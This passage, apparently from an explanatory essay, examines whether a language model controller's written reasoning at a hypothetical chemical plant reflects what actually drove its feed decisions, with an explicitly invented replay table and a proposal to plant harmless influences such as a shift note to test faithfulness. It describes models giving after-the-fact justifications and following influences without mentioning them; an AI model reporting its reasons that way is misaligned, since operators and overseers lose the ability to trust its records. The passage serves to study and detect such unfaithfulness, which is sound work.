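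Numerical commands make testing easier because values such as 12.0 and 10.5 m³/h can be compared directly. Project Ariadne relies on a second language model to judge similarity, which is one of its main weaknesses. However, many commands require so little calculation that a capable model may not need to write anything down. It can probably multiply 30 by 0.35 without showing its work, and the evidence suggests that written reasoning is least informative when the model could have done without it. The reasoning is more likely to be faithful for a harder task, such as scheduling eight reactors around the next day's electricity prices, but the text would be longer and fewer people would read it.

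Repetition cuts both ways. A model trained on thousands of similar feed decisions may come to resemble the version of Qwen that had its decision ready before writing a word. Any reason it then adds is an after-the-fact justification, even if the software puts it first in the record. But repetition also lets engineers study the log as a whole, much as the rental study compared reported weights with a hundred choices. Suppose they replay 50 feed cuts, removing one factor at a time, and get these invented results:

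| Factor | Entries that cite it | Cuts that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 41 | 2 |
| Cooling-water flow | 9 | 44 |
| Note from the previous shift | 0 | 4 |

The log is badly wrong about the temperature, but consistently so. The engineers now know that "reactor temperature rising" usually means a loss of cooling water, and they can tell the operators this until someone fixes the log. The four cuts that depended on a note are more worrying, because nobody could identify them from the log entries. They are also the plant's closest equivalent to the cases in which models and people failed to mention hints and stocking positions.

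An influence that nobody thought to remove, such as pump 4, would be missing from both columns. Turpin's team and Anthropic knew what to look for because they had added the influences themselves. A plant could do the same in replays by adding a few harmless influences, such as a shift note that recommends 11.8 m³/h, and counting how often the controller follows the note without mentioning it.
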